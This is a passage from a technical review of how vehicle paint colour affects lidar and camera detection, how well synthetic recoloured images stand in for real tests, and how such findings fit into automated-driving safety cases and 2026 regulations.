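At the greatest distance the sensor can measure, *P* is equal to the weakest pulse it can register. Solving for *R* shows that this maximum range is proportional to the square root of *ρ*. If a lidar can register a surface with 80% reflectivity at 200 metres, its range for a surface with 10% reflectivity is

200 × √(0.10 / 0.80) = 71 metres.

A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 200 metres in 6 seconds and 71 metres in about 2. A quoted range therefore means little unless the target's reflectivity is also given. Comparing figures from different companies is even harder because manufacturers measure range in different ways, according to *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025).

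The formula fits matt surfaces better than car paint, which usually has a glossy clear coat. A glossy surface reflects part of the beam like a mirror, and this light misses the sensor unless the panel faces it. In one test, *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) recorded only one lidar point from the front of a car without a licence plate at 30 to 50 metres. The researchers think mirror-like reflection was largely responsible. According to *Improvement of Black Car Paint for Enhanced Visibility to LiDAR Systems*, the combination of black paint and certain orientations can make a car invisible to a lidar.

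### Measurements by colour

Sabiha, Guo and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effects of Paint Colors on LiDAR Point Cloud Intensities* (2022), measured how paint affects lidar intensity, which is the strength of the returned light in the sensor's own units. They applied three automotive paints to a cardboard sheet and a traffic cone, and recorded both with a lidar mounted on a car.

| Object and distance | Colour | Average intensity | Points |
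|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard, 20 feet | Unpainted brown | 696 | 296 |
| Cardboard, 20 feet | Metallic blue | 983 | 295 |
| Cardboard, 20 feet | Jet black | 605 | 291 |
| Cone, 16 feet | Unpainted orange | 2,030 | 296 |
| Cone, 16 feet | Silver | 680 | 291 |
| Cone, 16 feet | Metallic blue | 635 | 295 |
| Cone, 20 feet | Unpainted orange | 1,727 | 46 |
| Cone, 20 feet | Silver | 548 | 25 |
| Cone, 20 feet | Metallic blue | 115 | 9 |

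On the cardboard, black paint returned 38% less light than blue but produced almost as many points. At six metres even the weaker pulses were strong enough to register, so colour changed the intensity of the returned light without hiding the object. The orange cone's high average is partly due to a reflective strip, so that average can't be fairly compared with those of the painted versions.

The drop in points between 16 and 20 feet is suspiciously large. An object that moves from 16 to 20 feet covers (16/20)² = 64% of its former area in the sensor's view, so the orange cone should have kept about 190 of its 296 points, but it kept only 46. Something other than distance and paint probably changed, perhaps the cone's position or the way the researchers cropped the data. They also give the intensity scale as 1 to 256 but report values above 4,000. They conclude that someone could paint a car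 to fool a lidar, but a test on a cone at such short range is weak evidence for that.

Colour has little effect on the measured distance once a lidar sensor registers a point. *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) tested eight colours at about 2.4 metres. The sensor measured 2,438 millimetres for black and between 2,457 and 2,461 millimetres for the other seven, a difference of at most 0.9%. The researchers conclude that colour hardly matters for measuring distance on autonomous cars. This may be true for nearby objects, but the test doesn't show whether a black car at 150 metres returns any points to measure.

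In *Investigation of Influence from Variation in Color on LiDAR Sensor*, Sequeira, Harlapur and colleagues (2021) recorded three cars of different colours with lidar at various angles and distances. They found that colour had a considerable influence on the data, and warn that this can affect software that estimates how an imminent crash will unfold. Each colour appeared on only one car, so differences in body shape or paint condition could also have contributed to the result.

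### A black car that is bright in infrared

Automotive lidars typically use infrared light at 905 or 1,550 nanometres, as *Unsettled Topics Concerning Coating Detection by LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) explains. People can't see these wavelengths, so a paint's visible colour doesn't determine how well the paint reflects them. Ordinary black paint contains carbon black, a pigment that absorbs both visible and infrared light, but other pigments can look just as dark and reflect infrared well.

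The trade publication European Coatings reports on a black coating that reflects less than 5% of visible light but 67.8% of light at 905 nanometres and 48.8% at 1,550 nanometres. It describes this as an improvement of up to eight times. Under the square-root rule, eight times the reflectivity gives 2.8 times the range, which would increase the 71 metres in the earlier example back to 200, although the car would look as dark to a camera as before.

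Materials with different visible colours can also have nearly the same reflectance at a lidar's wavelength. *Cyclops* (2026) introduces a model that generates colour images from lidar intensity. For such materials, the model tends to produce the most common colour for that reflectance in its training data, so the image may look plausible but have the wrong colour. A tester who wants to know how paint affects a lidar therefore has to measure the paint's infrared reflectivity rather than rely on its visible colour.

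### What combining sensors can repair

Since cameras and lidars respond to different properties, one can sometimes compensate for the other. A lidar emits its own light, so it can detect a white trailer that barely stands out against a bright sky. A camera can detect a black car in daylight even if the paint reflects too little laser light for the lidar. Radar uses radio waves and is largely unaffected by the colour of paint.

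The benefit of using two sensors depends on whether they miss different objects. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of cars. If their misses are independent, both miss the same car in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). Now suppose that 10% of the cars are black ones at night, and that each sensor misses 41% of these and 1% of the rest, with independent misses within each group. Each sensor still misses 5% overall, but both miss the same car in 1.7% of cases (0.10 × 0.41² + 0.90 × 0.01²), about seven times as often.

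How the software combines camera and lidar data also matters. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) includes a real example from a rainy day in which a black car returned almost no lidar points, while a white car beside it returned a normal number. Some fusion methods attach the matching part of the camera image to each lidar point. If the black car returns no points, these methods have nothing to attach its image to, even if the car is clearly visible in the picture.

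The researchers imitated this kind of failure by deleting lidar points inside the boxes around objects, with a probability of 50%. They also tested other faults, such as a narrower lidar view and mud on the camera lens. Most of the fusion methods failed when a fault disrupted the lidar data, while faults in the camera images did less damage. The researchers propose that a combined system should never do worse than the working sensor would alone. Running a separate detector for each sensor and merging the boxes afterwards comes closer to meeting that standard, but such a system is harder to train as a whole. The benchmark deleted points regardless of the car's colour and tested methods from 2022 or earlier, so it doesn't show how often black paint makes a current system fail.

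In the clothing tests, all three cars used cameras and two also had radar, according to Kidd and Spivey. Only the Forester performed well, so at least one of the two cars that did poorly with the reflective strips had radar. Having radar was therefore not enough, because a second sensor helps only if the software acts on what it detects.

### Evidence from crashes

The crash most often linked to an object's colour happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when a lorry turned left across the road. The car drove under the lorry's trailer, and the car's driver died. Tesla said in June that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky.

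The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. It said that automatic braking systems of that period were designed mainly to deal with rear-end collisions and were not expected to handle a vehicle crossing the car's path. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, concluded in its 2017 report that the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention had probably caused the crash. It linked that inattention to overreliance on the automation.

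The car did not brake for a white trailer in bright light, but the crash does not establish that the white paint was the reason. The system may have been unable to identify any trailer crossing its path, in which case it might have failed in the same way with a red or black one. To find out whether the colour mattered, a tester would have to repeat the approach with trailers of different colours, at the same height and under the same sky.

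No official investigation appears to have named a vehicle's colour as the cause of a crash involving driver assistance. This is only weak evidence that colour is harmless, because investigators can rarely find out how the system would have responded to a car in different paint. There is slightly more official support for an effect from emergency lights. When the *PaniCar* researchers reported their results, NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing lights in certain circumstances. The researchers began their study because of 16 Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles, but they note that driver distraction was a primary cause and that they had no access to the cars' footage.

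In autumn 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made a remark about grey kittens on grey tarmac, another example of low contrast. The remark suggests a test case, but it doesn't establish how often a system misses such an animal or whether its colour is to blame. A kitten 15 centimetres tall would be only about 10 pixels high at 20 metres in an image from the nuScenes front camera, so a detector might miss it in any colour. A useful test would place grey, black and white models of the same size on the same tarmac and record the distance at which the detector first finds each one.

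## Matched real and synthetic scenes: whether a synthetic test measures the real system

An editing tool can recolour thousands of cars with little effort, while the braking tests with real dummies each covered fewer than 200 runs. But a miss on an edited picture of a brown car matters for safety only if the detector would also miss a real brown car.

The ideal check would be to photograph the same cars in both colours. Suppose a tester photographs 400 silver cars, wraps them all in brown film and photographs them again from the same spots. The tester also recolours the silver photographs brown by computer. A detector misses 20 of the real brown cars (5%) and 30 of the edited ones (7.5%). Chance alone would put 1.5 cars in both groups on average (30 × 20/400). If 12 cars are in both, then 40% of the synthetic misses are also real ones, and a synthetic miss is a useful warning. If only one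 or two are, the synthetic test gives about the right miss rate but doesn't show which cars the detector will miss.

Nobody appears to have published a test of car colour that uses matched real and synthetic scenes. Boreiko and colleagues compared real and synthetic pictures only for hidden cars. Other researchers have compared how models respond to real and synthetic versions of the same scene, and have tested whether detectors rank in the same order on both kinds of image.

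### The same output for different reasons

The 2024 paper *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity* gives a precise meaning to a common complaint about simulators, that "photo-realistic is not real". It points out that a synthetic image can closely match a photograph in its pixels and still cause the network to produce a different output.

Comparing the outputs is a more direct check, but it can also mislead. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a steering model that predicts the same angle for a photograph and its synthetic copy. The model relies on lane boundaries and road texture in the photograph, but in the copy it relies on flaws in the generated sky. Its output on the copy is therefore a poor guide to what it will do on a real road.

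The same could happen with a recoloured car. A detector might detect a real brown car by its wheels and windows, but detect an edited one partly by a bright rim that the editing tool left around the bodywork. It would then pass the synthetic test with the help of the rim, which real cars don't have.

### Decisive-Feature Fidelity step by step

Safaei and colleagues detect such differences with Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF), which compares the parts of two images that most affect a model's output. The model stays unchanged.

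The method starts by looking for the smallest change to an image that shifts the output by a set amount. For a steering model, the target is a shift of 0.1 in the predicted steering value. For a segmentation model, it is a shift of 0.1 in the average probability that a pixel belongs to the class of interest. Starting from the original image *x*, an algorithm adjusts the pixels over 60 or 80 steps to find an image *x*′ that minimises

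(*s*(*x*′) − target)² + *w* × mean|*x*′ − *x*| + *λ* × TV(*x*′)

where *s* is the model's output reduced to one number. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises changing the image, and the third (total variation) penalises speckle. Of all the images that achieve at least 80% of the shift, the algorithm keeps the one closest to the original. This is the smallest change it found, and a smaller one may exist.

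To locate the change, the method next computes a map *M* of the average absolute change at each pixel over the three colour channels. It then averages *M* over a grid of 16 by 16 cells.

It does this separately for the real and the synthetic image, and compares the two grids cell by cell:

DFF = (1/256) × Σ (*M*_real − *M*_synthetic)²

The sum runs over the 256 cells. Despite the name, a lower DFF means that the two maps are more alike.

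An invented example with only four cells shows what the number measures.

| | Sky | Building | Left lane line | Right lane line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Synthetic copy A | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Synthetic copy B | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Both copies have a DFF of (0.04² + 0.04²)/4 = 0.0008. In copy A, the sky has replaced one of the lane lines as evidence. In copy B, the evidence is in the right place, but a change must be twice as large to shift the output by the same amount. Because DFF alone doesn't distinguish these cases, Safaei and colleagues repeated their main analysis with maps rescaled so that only the location counted, and the correlations changed by at most 0.05.

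### Grouping the evidence by road, sky and vehicle

A second measure, Concept-Decisive Feature Fidelity (C-DFF), shows which kinds of object account for a difference. A segmentation network, Mask2Former, labels each part of the image as road, sky, car and so on. For each class *k*, the method averages the map over the cells with that label, which gives an importance *c*ₖ. Using the average instead of the total stops the road from dominating merely because it is large. C-DFF is the mean squared difference in importance over all *K* classes:

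C-DFF = (1/*K*) × Σ (*c*ₖ,synthetic − *c*ₖ,real)²

The unsquared differences also show whether each class influenced the outputs more in real or synthetic images. In the experiment described below, poles, terrain, traffic lights and vegetation had less influence in synthetic images than in real ones. Sky, buildings and fences seemed to have more, but the confidence intervals for those three differences include zero. The figure for traffic lights is noisy because they fill only a few cells of the grid.

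For a recoloured car, the interesting comparison would be between how much the detector relies on the car and how much it relies on the road around it. If the detector relies less on the bodywork and more on the surroundings after an edit, the tester should check the surroundings for traces of the editing tool.

### Ten generators and three models

Virtual KITTI 2 uses computer graphics to recreate some of the real drives in KITTI frame by frame, with the same camera path. Safaei and colleagues selected 96 matching pairs from three scenes. They trained ten ControlNet generators to draw each scene from a map of its objects in the style of Virtual KITTI, and compared the results with the KITTI photographs.

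The tests covered two outputs of a network called YOLOP, which mark the drivable area and the lane lines, and a separate model that predicts a steering angle. None of these is an object detector.

If matching outputs implied matching evidence, output agreement would have a strong negative correlation with DFF. The table shows the average output agreement (1 is a perfect match) and the rank correlation between output agreement and DFF.

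| Model output | Average agreement | Correlation with DFF | 95% interval | Correlation in two other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.32 | +0.22 | 0.10 to 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | 0.45 | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.02 | −0.02 |

The correlations are weak, and the one for steering has the wrong sign. Safaei and colleagues conclude that similar outputs don't show that a model used similar evidence.

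Agreement averaged only 0.12 for lane lines, which means the model mostly gave different outputs for the photograph and its synthetic copy. The usual problem in this experiment was therefore a wrong output rather than a right one for the wrong reason. The researchers also counted 426 cases out of 2,880 in which a synthetic image ranked high for visual and output similarity but low for shared evidence. About 389 such cases would be expected if the two rankings were unrelated. An image can also rank high with a low absolute score, and one of the three illustrated cases has a lane-line agreement of only 0.20.

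Visual similarity was also only weakly related to DFF in most comparisons. But the researchers measured similarity to the Virtual KITTI rendering that the generator was trained to imitate, not to the photograph. The result therefore does little to show whether the model uses the same evidence in a photograph and in a synthetic image that closely resembles it.

Part of the weakness may also come from DFF itself, because a poor measure correlates weakly with everything. When the researchers measured the evidence with a different method, based on how sensitive the output is to each pixel, the results agreed well with DFF's for drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The researchers therefore recommend using DFF to pick out scenes that need a closer look, not to score individual generators.

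### A model with a planted shortcut

To test whether DFF responds when a model uses the wrong evidence, the researchers trained a steering model to rely on a cue they had planted. They added a small patch to the top left of the training images and made its brightness encode the correct steering value. One copy of the model learned to steer from the patch and almost ignore the road. Another copy trained on images in which the patch carried no information, so it still had to use the road.

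In a test on 60 new images, the patch encoded the original model's own prediction. Both copies then agreed with the original equally well (0.66), so comparing their outputs would not show that one of them relied on the patch. DFF did distinguish them. The distance it measured from the original model was 2.1 times as large for the copy that relied on the patch as for the one that used the road.

The map also highlighted the patch, though not very sharply. The patch covered 4.9% of the image and received about 17% of the map's weight, 3.5 times what chance would give it. The other 83% fell elsewhere, although the model used hardly anything but the patch. A tester who didn't know about the patch might have overlooked it.

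This control compares different models on the same images, whereas the main experiment compares one model on real and synthetic images. It also worked only for steering; a similar construction failed for the two YOLOP outputs. An early attempt to plant a shortcut in the synthetic images themselves produced no significant response, which the researchers attribute to the simplified method they used to plant it.

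### Training generators to preserve the evidence

If DFF can measure a mismatch, engineers might use it to improve the synthetic images. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) reported some success with this in *Quantifying Fidelity*. They trained a small network to adjust a generator's settings, such as contrast and how strictly it follows the layout. When they tested it on 425 pairs, DFF fell for all three models.

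The 2026 experiment did not reproduce this improvement. It compared a baseline generator with nine others: three trained to preserve the model's output, three trained to preserve its decisive evidence, and three that also used the grouping by class. None of the nine had a significantly lower DFF or C-DFF than the baseline. The best average improvement was about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the intervals extend to about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a small benefit remains possible.

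The three generators tuned for the steering model also produced visibly broken scenes, with an average pixel error about three times the baseline's. The later study retrained the whole ControlNet instead of adjusting a few settings, and it also used a stricter set of image pairs, so it's unclear which change removed the earlier gain.

DFF is therefore better suited, for now, to inspecting a synthetic test than to repairing one. To adapt it to a car detector, researchers could use the confidence of the box around one car as the output to shift, and they would need a finer grid. A 16 by 16 grid over a whole KITTI photograph has cells of roughly 78 by 23 pixels, each large enough to contain a distant car and much of the road beside it.

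### Plain ovals on the road

A simpler test of what a detector responds to is to remove the object and leave only the traces of editing. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did this with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes, in this case "object on the street". They used photographs from LostAndFound, a dataset of small objects lying on roads, and replaced the real objects with unusual generated ones.

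Grounding DINO found the generated objects rather easily, so the researchers wondered whether it was reacting to the editing rather than the objects. To test this, they placed plain white or grey ovals where the objects had been, pasted in patches of road from elsewhere in the scene, and collected images in which the inpainting model had replaced the object with background.

| In place of the original object | Images | Detections |
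|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed (real object) | 179 | 162 (91%) |
| White oval | 179 | 175 (98%) |
| Grey oval | 179 | 162 (91%) |
| Generated object | 3,539 | 2,605 (74%) |
| Patch of road | 16 | 1 (6%) |
| Generated background | 21 | 0 |

The detector reported the grey ovals exactly as often as the real objects, and more often than the generated ones. Mütze and colleagues had expected the ovals to be hard to detect. They attribute the detections to the ovals' sharp edges, and don't find it surprising that an object detector responds to these. But the detector missed some ovals and reported almost none of the road patches or generated backgrounds, so they conclude that the content matters too, and that inpainting is a reasonable way to test these detectors.

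The generated backgrounds are the best evidence for that conclusion, because they contain the traces of a diffusion model but no object. However, finding no detections in only 21 images is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 13%. The ovals are harder to interpret because a grey oval on a road might be a lid or a sheet of metal, and "object on the street" is then not obviously a wrong answer.

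A test with recoloured cars usually counts a detection only if the detector labels the object "car", and a detector would be unlikely to give an oval that label. Sharp edges could still affect the result by raising the detector's confidence. A real brown car in front of autumn woods has a faint outline, but an edited one may have a crisp border where the tool blended it into the photograph. The synthetic test would then underestimate how often the detector misses brown cars. Redrawing can also blur a car and make it harder to find, in which case the test would overestimate the misses.

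### Whether detectors keep their order

Even if the scores on synthetic images are wrong, the test could still be useful for choosing between detectors if it ranks them in the same order as a real test. The evidence on this is mixed. Mütze and colleagues tested five detectors on real and generated objects. With the prompt "object", the detectors ranked in the same order on both sets. With "object on the street", YOLO-World ranked first on the real objects and third on the generated ones.

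Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, found similar disagreement in drone images. In a test with road debris, four vision-language models ranked in the same order on real and synthetic images, although all scored lower on the synthetic ones. In a second test, with vehicles and pedestrians, all four detectors scored higher on the synthetic images and their ranking changed.

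| Detector | AP, real images | AP, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

Faster R-CNN dropped from first place to last. The real scores lie within about 2 points of each other, and Zhi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this test, so the real order is uncertain. The two sets also showed different scenes. In a separate comparison, the synthetic images contained fewer small objects than real photographs of the same kinds of scene. This might favour some detectors, but the researchers don't claim that it caused the change in ranking.

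The results for weather are more encouraging. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested 40 segmentation models (again, not object detectors) on real and synthetic street scenes with fog, rain, snow, darkness or Indian roads. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correlation between real and synthetic scores ranged from 0.71 for India to 0.86 for rain. A larger generator, SDXL, raised the correlation to 0.93 for India but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.82 for snow. About 500 synthetic images were enough for a stable estimate.

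Loiseau and colleagues also checked whether the synthetic images predicted performance better than ordinary daytime photographs did. At night, the synthetic images' correlation with performance was more than twice as high. This comparison matters even more for colour, because a detector that finds silver cars well will usually find brown ones well too. In the invented figures below, the order of the detectors is the same in every column.

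| Detector | Real silver | Real brown | Synthetic silver | Synthetic brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| B | 91% | 87% | 86% | 85% |
| C | 84% | 82% | 78% | 76% |

The synthetic test puts the detectors in the correct order by the share of cars they find. But in that test detector A is the most sensitive to brown paint, its score falling by 5 points, while on real cars A is the least sensitive and B the most. A colour test should therefore compare how far each detector's score falls, as well as the scores themselves.

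### Checking a colour test

The null edit should use the same mask and blending as the real edit, so that both versions of the car have the same kind of border. The tester can check this by comparing the sharpness of the two outlines. The tester can also remove some cars, as in the test with generated backgrounds, to see whether the detector reports a car where only traces of the editing tool remain.

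Repeating the test with several generators helps to identify effects that depend on one tool, but the generators need to be different tools, because results from similar ones can match each other closely and match real results much less. Mütze and colleagues made four sets of generated objects with the same model and slightly different settings, and counted the misses in each scene. The counts for the four sets had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with each other, but only 0.44 to 0.61 with the counts for real objects. The real set has just one object per scene, which makes its counts noisier.

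Some real cars in both colours are therefore essential, and a handful won't be enough. In the earlier invented example, brown paint lowered recall by 2.5 points with a flip rate of 5.5%. With 100 real pairs, the 95% margin of error would be about ±4.6 points, too wide to distinguish that fall from no effect. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 330 independent pairs. Changes in the detector's confidence should be informative with fewer pairs.

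To compare detectors, the tester can use the bootstrap procedure of Zhi and colleagues, which repeatedly samples the images at random, with replacement, and recalculates every detector's score on each sample. Two detectors keep their order if the 95% intervals for the difference between their scores lie on the same side of zero for real and synthetic images. If either interval includes zero, the comparison is unresolved. In the road-debris test, three of the six pairs of models kept their order and three were unresolved, even though ranking the models by score alone gave the same order on real and synthetic images. In a colour test, the tester can apply the same procedure to the fall in recall from silver to brown.

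## Using the results in a safety argument for automated driving

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a manufacturer has to include the finding from the earlier invented example, in which the detector missed 6.2% of cars after a null edit and 8.5% after the tool had painted them brown. The manufacturer can tell little about safety from this difference of 2.3 percentage points until it has worked out how often the extra misses would lead to a collision.

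Three documents describe how to build a safety argument for automated driving. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards caused by weaknesses in the design rather than by malfunctions. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for components that use machine learning. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain.

### From a missed box to a collision

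The argument starts with the hazard, which is a dangerous behaviour of the vehicle rather than an error of the detector. Here, the hazard is that the vehicle brakes too late for a stopped brown car, or does not brake at all. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer assesses how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could still prevent it, and decides how much risk is acceptable.

Next, the manufacturer looks for the triggering condition, ISO 21448's term for the circumstances in which a design weakness leads to dangerous behaviour. "A brown car" is probably too broad. The detector may fail only when the car is distant and stands in front of autumn woods at dusk, so paired tests have to vary those factors. Following ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer then turns the finding into requirements for the model and its data. For example, recall for brown cars may have to be within half a percentage point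 of recall for silver ones, and the test set may need a minimum number of brown cars at dusk.

Exposure is how often the vehicle meets the triggering condition. According to Motor1, about 1% of cars worldwide are brown. In the invented example below, a fleet comes up behind 200,000 stopped cars a year. The detector finds 0.5% of brown cars and 0.1% of other cars too late for the vehicle to stop. The vehicle's other sensors make up for 95% of these failures.

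| | Other colours | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped cars met in a year | 198,000 | 2,000 |
| Found too late by the detector | 198 | 10 |
| Collisions after the other sensors have helped | 9.9 | 0.5 |

Brown cars account for only 0.5 of the 10.4 expected collisions, so removing the colour effect would prevent fewer than one collision every two years. But a brown car is five times as likely to be hit as any other. A safety case that gives only the total would not show this difference. The result also depends heavily on the other sensors making up for 95% of the failures with brown cars. If they made up for only half, the expected collisions with brown cars would rise from 0.5 to 5.

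The percentages in this table refer to whole approaches, while a paired test on photographs counts misses in single images. To get from one to the other, the manufacturer needs to know at what distance the detector first finds the car. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use a simple formula for the stopping distance in metres:

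stopping distance = *s* × *r* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 × *f*)

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75), the vehicle travels 13.4 metres before it brakes and 12.4 metres while braking, 25.8 metres in all. If the detector first finds the brown car at 20 metres, the vehicle hits it at about 33 km/h. If detection comes at 15 metres, the impact speed is about 45 km/h. On wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25), the stopping distance is 50.7 metres. At this speed, a colour effect that delays detection from 60 metres to 40 therefore still leaves enough room to stop on a dry road, but not on a wet one.

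The mitigation could be better training data, another sensor or a lower speed. ISO 21448 also allows the manufacturer to restrict where and when the system operates. This works for fog or darkness but not for paint, because the manufacturer can't control the colour of other cars on the road. At best, the manufacturer can exclude the conditions in which brown paint impairs detection, such as unlit roads.

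Some risk remains after any mitigation, and the manufacturer has to justify accepting it. ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to assess known and unknown dangerous scenarios and to monitor the vehicles once they are on the road. UL 4600 sets no numerical pass mark, but it requires the manufacturer to track indicators that would reveal a false assumption in the safety argument. One such indicator could be how often the lidar detects a brown car well before the camera does.

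None of the three documents appears to set a requirement for the colour of objects. They describe how to search for dangerous conditions and leave the manufacturer to identify them.

### What the rules required in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They also need an audited safety management system and must monitor the vehicles after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one version of the rules, also lists a documented safety case and virtual, track and real-road tests.

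The forum adopted identical rules under two agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China aren't members of that agreement and voted under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition of approvals. The rules don't cover driver assistance, so they wouldn't apply to the braking systems that IIHS and AAA tested with dummies.

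The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early October 2026. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026), and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notice. That is consistent with the January 2027 date a UN official gave the news agency AFP, but not with WAM's "roughly one month". Guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft in the spring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a working group has the safety-case provisions on its December agenda.

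The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. A European Commission proposal (2025) explains that UN regulations enter the EU's approval system either as requirements or as alternatives to EU law. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark, and in 2025 the government aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which have traditionally not included a driving test for automated systems. The vote in June doesn't change that by itself, because the 1998 agreement only requires a country to consider adopting the rules into its own law.

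Neither summary of the UN rules mentions the colour of objects, and the EU, UK and US rules don't appear to set a requirement about it either. The general clauses can still apply. For example, a manufacturer that knows its detector detects brown cars late would struggle to claim "no unreasonable risk" without addressing the problem.

WAM also reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A manufacturer that relies on recoloured images would presumably have to show that the detector responds to them as it does to real cars. Safaei and colleagues describe their check on synthetic scenes as a diagnostic rather than a safety certificate.

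### The requirement to see what people see

Human perception can serve as a benchmark for vision, much as a competent human driver does for driving. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues, proposes that a model should withstand any change to an image that doesn't affect what people perceive. For example, a detector should still recognise a car if people can. This gives testers a reason for choosing a particular range of changes, which a fixed list of five severity levels doesn't provide.

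That first paper used an algorithm in place of a human observer. For one street photograph, the algorithm classified random noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for such figures, the noise has a standard deviation of about a quarter of the full range, which anyone would notice. The researchers then added much weaker noise to the photograph and ran the object detector YOLOv4. It now misclassified a sign as a traffic light, but it also detected a car that it had missed in the original photograph. Both changes count as failures under the proposed requirement.

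In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used the judgements of about 2,000 people in place of an algorithm's output. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers applied eight types of change to the images, including blur, frost, brightness and colour jitter. For each type, they made 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image.

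They measured the size of each change on a scale from 0 (invisible, or an improvement) to 1, using a standard formula for how much visual information an image has lost. They then found the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For blur this was 0.98, so people could still recognise cars in images that had lost almost all their detail. For colour jitter it was 0.48, the lowest of the eight types of change.

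Within this range, a model's accuracy on the altered images must be no lower than on the originals, and its answers must stay the same as often as they do after minimal changes. A tester can check the second requirement on any collection of photographs, because it doesn't require correct labels.

The 13 models tested were image classifiers, not object detectors. None met the requirements with 95% confidence, though many came close. With random noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell by 0.45 points from 99.5%. The standard error was 0.61 points, so the researchers could only be 95% confident that the true fall was below 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45 points, and the requirement allows no fall. With the same standard error, a model with no measured fall in accuracy would also have failed, because its limit would have been 1.0 point. The test therefore did not confirm that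 the models were robust enough, but it did not show that they lacked robustness either. A practical version would allow a small margin, say half a point, and use enough images to detect a fall of that size.

The main objection to using the experiment for paint is that it doesn't cover paint. All eight changes alter the whole image, and the scale measures loss of image quality, so it doesn't naturally apply to a car that is brown instead of silver. In their first paper, Hu and colleagues left changes such as different clothes on a pedestrian to future work because they couldn't express them as formal transformations. Image editors can now make such changes, so a tester could show people edited pairs for 200 milliseconds and compare their loss in performance with the detector's. If people recognised silver and brown cars equally well and the detector lost 2.3 points, the detector would fail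 the test.

Human vision can also be too low a standard. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white trailer against the bright sky in the Florida crash. A detector that missed the trailer could still meet a requirement based on what people see, but an automated vehicle has to stop for the trailer. Such a requirement is better suited to setting a minimum than to showing that the vehicle is safe.

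### How many combinations a test must cover

A safety case also has to show that the tests covered enough conditions. For example, ten colours, six body types, eight viewing angles, five distances and four light conditions give 10 × 6 × 8 × 5 × 4 = 9,600 combinations.

The number of images needed for each combination depends on the miss rate the tester wants to rule out. If the detector misses 1% of cars in one combination, the chance of no misses in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%. The tester can therefore be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1% after 300 trials without a miss. Testing all 9,600 combinations this way takes 2.88 million images. At SCROD's 50 seconds per image, a single graphics processor would need about four and a half years, and a hundred would need about 17 days.

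Chance is a bigger obstacle than computing time, because with so many combinations some results will be misleading. If the true miss rate were 1% for every combination, about 470 combinations would still show no miss in 300 trials. If it were only 0.1%, about 2,500 would show at least one, and the tester would have to investigate or retest each of them. To be 95% confident that every combination has a miss rate below 1%, the tester would need about 1,210 trials without a miss in each, or 11.6 million images in total.

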